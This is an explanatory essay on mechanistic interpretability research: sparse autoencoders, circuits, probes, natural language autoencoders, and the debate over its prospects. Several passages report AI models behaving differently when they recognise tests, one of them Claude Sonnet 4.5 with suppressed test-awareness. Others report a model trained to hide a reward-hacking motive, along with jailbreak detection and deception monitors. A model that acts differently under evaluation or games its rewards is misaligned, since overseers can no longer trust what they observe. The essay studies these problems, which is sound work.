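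To see how common this was, the researchers collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions in BERT's activations. Two annotators looked for patterns in these sets and in random sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 80% |
| Most active for a random direction | 82% |
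| Chosen at random | 14% |

A consistent pattern among a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron is special, because the top examples for an arbitrary direction are just as consistent. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the study's four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from one neighbourhood and so resemble each other, but in a different collection, the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

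The study predates sparse autoencoders for large language models. An autoencoder's features deserve more attention than random directions because they are learned through training, but they are named in the same way, so the advice applies to them too.

### A circuit with new answer labels

An explanation based on a circuit can also fail when the format of a task changes. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Out of about 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model usually gave the first question's answer.

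Some of the heads attended to the letter of the correct answer and copied it to the output. The researchers guessed that these heads looked for "the Nth item in a list". They reduced the calculation that decides where each head attends to three dimensions, and on ordinary questions this cost no performance. They then varied the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result with the simplified heads |
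|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers, or no introduction | Little change |
| Random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D | Recovered a third to half of the loss |
| Numbers in place of letters | The heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The result with random letters shows that "Nth item" only partly explains the heads' behaviour, which also depended on the particular letters A to D. The result with numbers is harder to interpret, because Chinchilla itself did poorly on those prompts. Lieberum and colleagues described the heads' behaviour in six lines of code, but warned that the variable names were correct only to a first approximation and would not reliably predict what happens with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

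*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that even variants of a single task can produce circuits that share few connections and explain each other's prompts poorly. It proposes grouping prompts that the model seems to process alike, then finding a circuit for each group. This may improve accuracy, but it replaces one small circuit with several. Different circuits may still implement the same mechanism, a possibility that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines.

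### Arithmetic by overlapping rules

In some cases, a network may have no short algorithm to find. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Its main example was Llama 3 8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token. A circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs preserved 96% of the model's performance when everything else was set to its average activation.

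The later MLPs produced the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, accounted for most of the computation. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Together the neurons favoured the right answer, though none determined it alone.

In the following simplified version, the rule for 150 to 180 is real and the other three are invented. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it:

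| Possible answer to 226 − 68 | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | 140 to 160 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the rule about the last digit, 158 and 156 would tie. The model that ranks parses for the English Resource Grammar adds up evidence in a similar way.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. When they disabled all the neurons assigned to one type, accuracy on prompts to which that type applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It usually fell less on other prompts. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. When they disabled neurons from several types that applied to the same prompt, accuracy dropped much further.

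The rules also helped explain the model's mistakes. On prompts that the model got wrong, the applicable neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, though there were no fewer of them than on other prompts. The classification was loose, since a neuron could count as an example of a rule with an overlap of just over 60%. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves, and they caution that a model reading numbers digit by digit might work differently.

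If this account is right, a description of the model as subtracting column by column would predict most of its answers but be wrong about how it finds them. A faithful description would need a long list of approximate rules and their weights, even though the circuit is a small part of the network.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

A model that is neither unique nor complete can still be useful. The usual test is whether it performs a practical task better than a simpler method. For detecting a property, the simpler method is often a linear probe, which calculates

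probability of the property = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

from the activations x₁, x₂ and so on in one layer, with weights learned from labelled examples. A sparse probe uses the same formula with the strengths of a few autoencoder features in place of the raw activations.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested both on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They had expected a classifier that used a few meaningful features to pick up fewer accidental patterns from the training prompts than one that used thousands of raw activations. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that the linear probes were nearly perfect and the autoencoders did worse. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

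Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion in an independent benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested conditions in which interpretable features ought to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoder probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. The researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

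Other studies had reported good classification with autoencoder features. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that the findings need not conflict, because the studies used different features, classifiers and baselines. In Kantamneni's experiments, for instance, autoencoders seemed to have an advantage when they combined information from all the tokens in a text. The advantage shrank when the researchers compared them with a linear probe that could also use all the tokens.

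A linear probe with near-perfect detection in one test may not be a reliable monitor elsewhere. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It also found that a threshold that worked on one dataset did not work on another.

The evidence is more evenly divided on steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used the same benchmark's ratings with Google's Gemma 2 9B and reported that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

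In an earlier comparison, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, using little labelled data. Disabling autoencoder features also worked better there than the other methods they tried. Samuel Marks and colleagues used circuits of such features to remove bias from a classifier, although simply deleting gendered words later proved effective on a similar task.

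Most of these comparisons start with a concept the researcher can already name. This favours probes, because someone can collect the labelled examples they need. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Kenny Peng and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 that researchers should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

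## The argument from grammar history, premise by premise

The weak results of sparse autoencoders against simple probes added to a wider dispute about what interpretability should try to achieve. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue for spending much less on attempts to explain networks part by part. They compare a large AI model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Compression preserves the main patterns but loses the edge cases, where the risks often are.

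They also list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, but they barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It finds patterns across many neurons and uses them to control behaviour, without first working out the circuits behind them.

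In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced a less drastic change. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chose safety problems on which it could measure success, and tried the simplest methods first. Ambitious work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress, and most techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps.

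The team's main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. Without needing to understand how it did so, Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

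In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares this to using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions about a program at once, and compares other methods to printing a few values at a time. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning when models change. As a sign of progress, Gao notes that the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while weight-sparse networks handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Gao concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures so far.

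Jacob Steinhardt took a third position in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which proposes training AI assistants to interpret neural networks. An assistant would learn from a task that requires some knowledge of a network's internal structure, such as predicting the effect of an intervention. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), including Steinhardt, built such an assistant in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. One part compresses the network's activations into a sparse set of concepts, and another uses only those concepts to predict the network's behaviour or answer a user's questions.

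### Explanations in plain English

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, describe activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the network they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training has four steps:

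1. Run the original network on ordinary text and record its activations at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Feed an activation to the verbaliser in the place where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
3. Give only this explanation to the reconstructor, which predicts the activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to make its prediction more accurate, and reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to accurate predictions.

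The researchers score the pair by the share of variance it explains:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

An explanation can score well without being true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for departing from the verbaliser's initial style keeps the explanations readable.

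The explanations can suggest ideas that nobody thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the explanations well before the model wrote any, as if the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

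The explanations also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare each claim with the text | A substantial share of claims were false, and training did not reduce it |
| See whether a claim recurs at neighbouring words | Recurring claims were more likely to be true |
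| Delete a claim and reconstruct the activation again | Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but individual results were noisy |
| Paraphrase the explanation or translate it into French | The score fell only slightly, so it did not depend much on exact wording |
| Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation and shift the activation to match | The model changed the rhyme it was writing about half the time |

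*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that Anthropic looks for themes in the explanations and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

Claims about the model's own beliefs are harder to check than claims about the text. The explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers could not observe this belief, but when they made various tests more realistic, the signs of recognition tended to decrease. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these signs would also decrease if the activations represented only artificial wording or a benchmark's format.

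Their broader objection is that a reconstructor needs an explanation to identify an activation, not to describe it correctly. Suppose the two copies settled on this code:

| Text | True description | Coded description |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | "a recipe" | "a text about Norway" |
| Court ruling | "a court ruling" | "a text about Peru" |
| Love letter | "a love letter" | "a text about Kenya" |

The reconstructor could recover the activations equally well from either set of descriptions. Paraphrasing would not expose the code, because "the country whose capital is Lima" still means Peru. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known, pairs trained together consistently developed private codes with false wording.

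Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes classified the same activations better. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce false content with preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs.

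### The argument in five steps

The history of grammars suggests an argument against trying to reduce networks to readable symbolic models:

1. Grammars failed because language has a long tail, not because people made too little effort.
2. Networks learned from the same language, so a faithful model of a network inherits the tail.
3. A model without the tail is of little use for safety.
4. Human labour cannot close the gap.
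5. Learned methods will therefore win in interpretability, as they did in parsing.

Critics have made parts of this argument, but the full chain is a reconstruction. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the comparison with grammar in a 2023 debate with Lucius Bushnaq, transcribed in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. He pointed out that Chomsky and other linguists had worked extensively on the structure of language, yet their descriptions were always incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott make most of the claims about rare cases and labour but don't mention grammars. Steinhardt comes closest to the conclusion.

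### Why written grammars fell short

The English Resource Grammar is the best evidence that effort mattered. Twenty more years of rule-writing raised the share of sentences for which it produced any parse from about 18% to about 95%, so some of the gaps in earlier grammars probably came from a lack of labour. The long tail made grammar writing slow and left it unfinished, but did not prevent high coverage.

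Symbolic grammars also produced too many parses, largely because of ordinary constructions such as prepositional phrases, so rare constructions don't fully explain the grammars' decline. Ranking the parses statistically solved much of this problem, even in systems that kept their hand-written rules.

Interpretability may have a similar surplus of explanations, although neither Segerie nor Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the parallel. Even the tiny XOR network had dozens of working circuits, each with many possible readings. English speakers can usually tell which parse of a sentence is right, so annotators could build treebanks, and programs learned from these to choose between parses. Nobody can yet recognise the right explanation of a large network so easily, and there is no equivalent of a treebank for whole networks.

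### Whether a faithful model inherits the tail

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about programs that recognise pedestrians. Hinton said that if simple rules could do the job, someone would have solved the problem long ago. By the same reasoning, a network that handles rare constructions must contain either general mechanisms or stored exceptions for them.

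Bushnaq gave the most direct reply in the debate with Segerie. A network with more weights than training examples could memorise the examples. If it also does well on new data, Bushnaq argued, its algorithm must have a description shorter than the weights. In Bushnaq's view, researchers find only a mess because they treat neurons as the basic units, which is like studying a laptop's software by naming its transistors. With the right units, they might recover something like program code. In 2023, the only network Bushnaq would call successfully reverse-engineered was a small one that did modular addition, the arithmetic used for clock times.

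A shorter description may still be far too long to read. GPT-3, the model Bushnaq discussed, has 175 billion weights, which occupy 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A description a thousand times shorter would be about as long as 600 novels. A shorter description may also be hard to understand.

Segerie suggested that some knowledge has no short description. Strong chess players memorise endgames, and a chess program might do the same. Bushnaq agreed that networks store some facts, but compared these to data on a hard disk, which researchers could set aside while studying how the network selects what to look up.

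Grammar writers had tried a similar separation, putting general rules in the grammar and facts about words in the lexicon. This saved a lot of repetition, but missing lexical entries still caused many failures. The facts were also hard to separate from the rules, because each verb's entry had to specify which phrases could follow it. A network's stored facts might be just as hard to separate from its algorithms.

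Interpretability researchers have an advantage that grammarians lacked. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Potts does not discuss grammars, but the point extends to them. Grammarians could ask speakers for their judgements but could not intervene in speakers' brains the way researchers can intervene in a network.

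This access makes an explanation easier to test, but not shorter. It may also help researchers find rare mechanisms, because these are present in the weights even when no sample text uses them. Current methods exploit this only partly, since they still rely on text to show which parts of a network matter. In May 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues judged that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models that people care about. Their test covered 28 million of a small model's 67 million weights, so how well the method handles rare cases in a large model has yet to be shown.

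Symbolic form would not guarantee readability either. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* discusses a causal model in which rain or a sprinkler makes a pavement wet. Replacing its labels with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged, but a reader can no longer tell what the model is about. A commenter adds that a model with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but that models with a trillion or a quadrillion are both uninterpretable. A faithful model of a large network may therefore need so many variables that symbolic form helps little.

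### Partial models and safety

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to partial models because unusual situations are often the dangerous ones. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people looking for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. A model's average coverage is weak evidence that it captures the dangerous cases. Suppose a partial model accounts for 95% of a network's behaviour, and dangerous behaviour occurs in one case in 100,000. The model could capture all or none of the dangerous cases, and the 95% would barely change.

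Whether this makes the model useless depends on its purpose. Commenting on Krueger's *Cars and Elephants* (2022), an essay critical of mechanistic interpretability, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research argued that partial understanding can provide evidence. He wrote that researchers do not need to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some indication of whether it is lying. Krueger replied that they probably do need to understand such things.

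The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports Greenblatt. One direction in the activations was enough to show that the original tests had given a misleading result, although it did not show how the model would behave in every situation. The audit is also weak evidence for sparse causal models in particular, because the successful method did not use one. A few months before the DeepMind team described the audit, Potts, a supporter of interpretability, wrote that the field still had no success story in AI safety.

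Partial models help much less with guarantees. In the same discussion, Scott Emmons asked how anyone could set limits on an AI system's behaviour while part of the system remained unexplained, since that part might break the limits. A commenter on Gao's post raised the same problem for someone who looks up only the details relevant to one question. To be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it.

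A partial model would be safer if it showed what it had missed. Neither Greenblatt nor Krueger discusses this possibility, but attribution graphs offer an example. Their error nodes showed researchers that they could not explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the scrambled malware request. A monitor could refer such cases to a person, but at present it would refer too many, because the graphs were satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts. Error nodes also don't show whether someone has mislabeled a feature.

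Natural language autoencoders give even less warning, since they produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate. Mistakes by smoothed parsers were hard to notice for a similar reason.

### Human labour and AI labour

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the Chinchilla study took months and only partly explained the heads it found. Circuits in weight-sparse networks take about a day each, but a large network would have many of them. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 10,000 subcomponents that play some role. One person spending an hour on each would need about six years. A network a thousand times larger, with proportionally more subcomponents, would take about 6,000 years. The hour and the proportional growth are assumptions, but even much more favourable ones would leave too much work for a small team.

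Human labour alone is therefore very unlikely to produce a complete account of a large network. But the argument needs the stronger claim that machines cannot do the work either, and the history of grammars is least helpful on this point. No computer in 1990 could read a sentence that the grammar had failed to handle, propose a sensible rule and test it. By 2026 language models were describing individual weights and investigating other models, and the DeepMind team listed the use of agents for such investigations among the field's successes.

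Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Developers had trained this Haiku to exploit supposed errors in the programs that score a model's responses during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, Sonnet found the reason for Haiku's odd behaviour in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

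The autoencoder clearly helped, but most attempts still failed. The choice of layer also mattered. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, output from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits of the model but not the motive behind them. The investigator was also less capable than the strongest models available by December 2026, so these figures do not show the limit of what AI labour can do.

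Computing costs also limit how much of this work AI can do. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and its developers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Cheaper models would raise that limit, but the explanations would still need to be checked for errors.

Even an accurate account might be too long for a person to understand. In the discussion of Krueger's essay, Emmons argued that if weaker AI systems understood a powerful one but people did not, it would still be uninterpretable to humans. Nanda considered this partly a matter of terminology. He would count it as success if people understood some of the system themselves and could use weaker AI systems to understand the rest, provided this was good enough to make AI systems safe. Using AI systems this way could thus solve the practical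 problem without producing the small, readable model that some researchers hoped for.

### Whether learned methods will win again

Steinhardt describes training interpretability assistants as the approach "most aligned with the bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's claim that simple methods which improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. The displacement of written grammars fits this claim well. Potts accepts the lesson but denies that it counts against interpretability. For example, researchers studied how transformers represent the positions of words and found better ways to encode them, which helped models handle much longer texts. They used an understanding of networks without building in human knowledge about language.

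Contrasting learned methods with sparse models also makes little sense, because sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all learn from data. The open question is whether a learned method should produce a structure people can inspect, or only answers.

In parsing, a better score usually meant better parses, because annotators had marked the correct structure of each sentence. Someone who wanted a parse did not need to know how the parser had found it. In interpretability, people want the explanation itself, and a high reconstruction score does not show that the explanation is true. This contrast is an inference from the history of parsing, but Šekrst and Geld's criticism of natural language autoencoders supports it.

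Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge related limits. They cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the verbaliser might infer things that the activation does not contain. Their method also does not show what algorithm connects one activation to the next. A learned explainer is itself a large neural network, so working out how it reached an explanation raises the original problem again.

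Researchers can still score part of understanding. Steinhardt suggests training assistants to make claims that people can test, and rewarding them when their answers help people do better. Nanda's team proposes testing an explanation by its predictions, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. Success on tasks like these would be better evidence of understanding than reconstruction. But the team warns against relying too heavily on any one task. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect test score and still miss strategic deception.

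Researchers can also change the networks they are trying to explain, whereas grammarians could not make English simpler. Krueger argued that if interpretable systems are feasible, it may be better to build them from the start than to reverse-engineer existing networks. He compared this to fixing a broken car, which may be easier than making an elephant work like one. John Wentworth objected that nobody yet knows how to build interpretable systems, and that studying existing networks might supply the missing principles.

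Gao's weight-sparse networks combine the two approaches because their mechanisms are learned in training but are easier to study. Gao thinks the method could lead to an interpretable network comparable to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that the patterns found there would help researchers interpret GPT-2. In 2025, Nanda's team saw no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

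Lower costs would remove only one of the obstacles. If a sparse network handled the rare cases of ordinary language as well as other networks do, it would still have to represent those cases somewhere in its weights.
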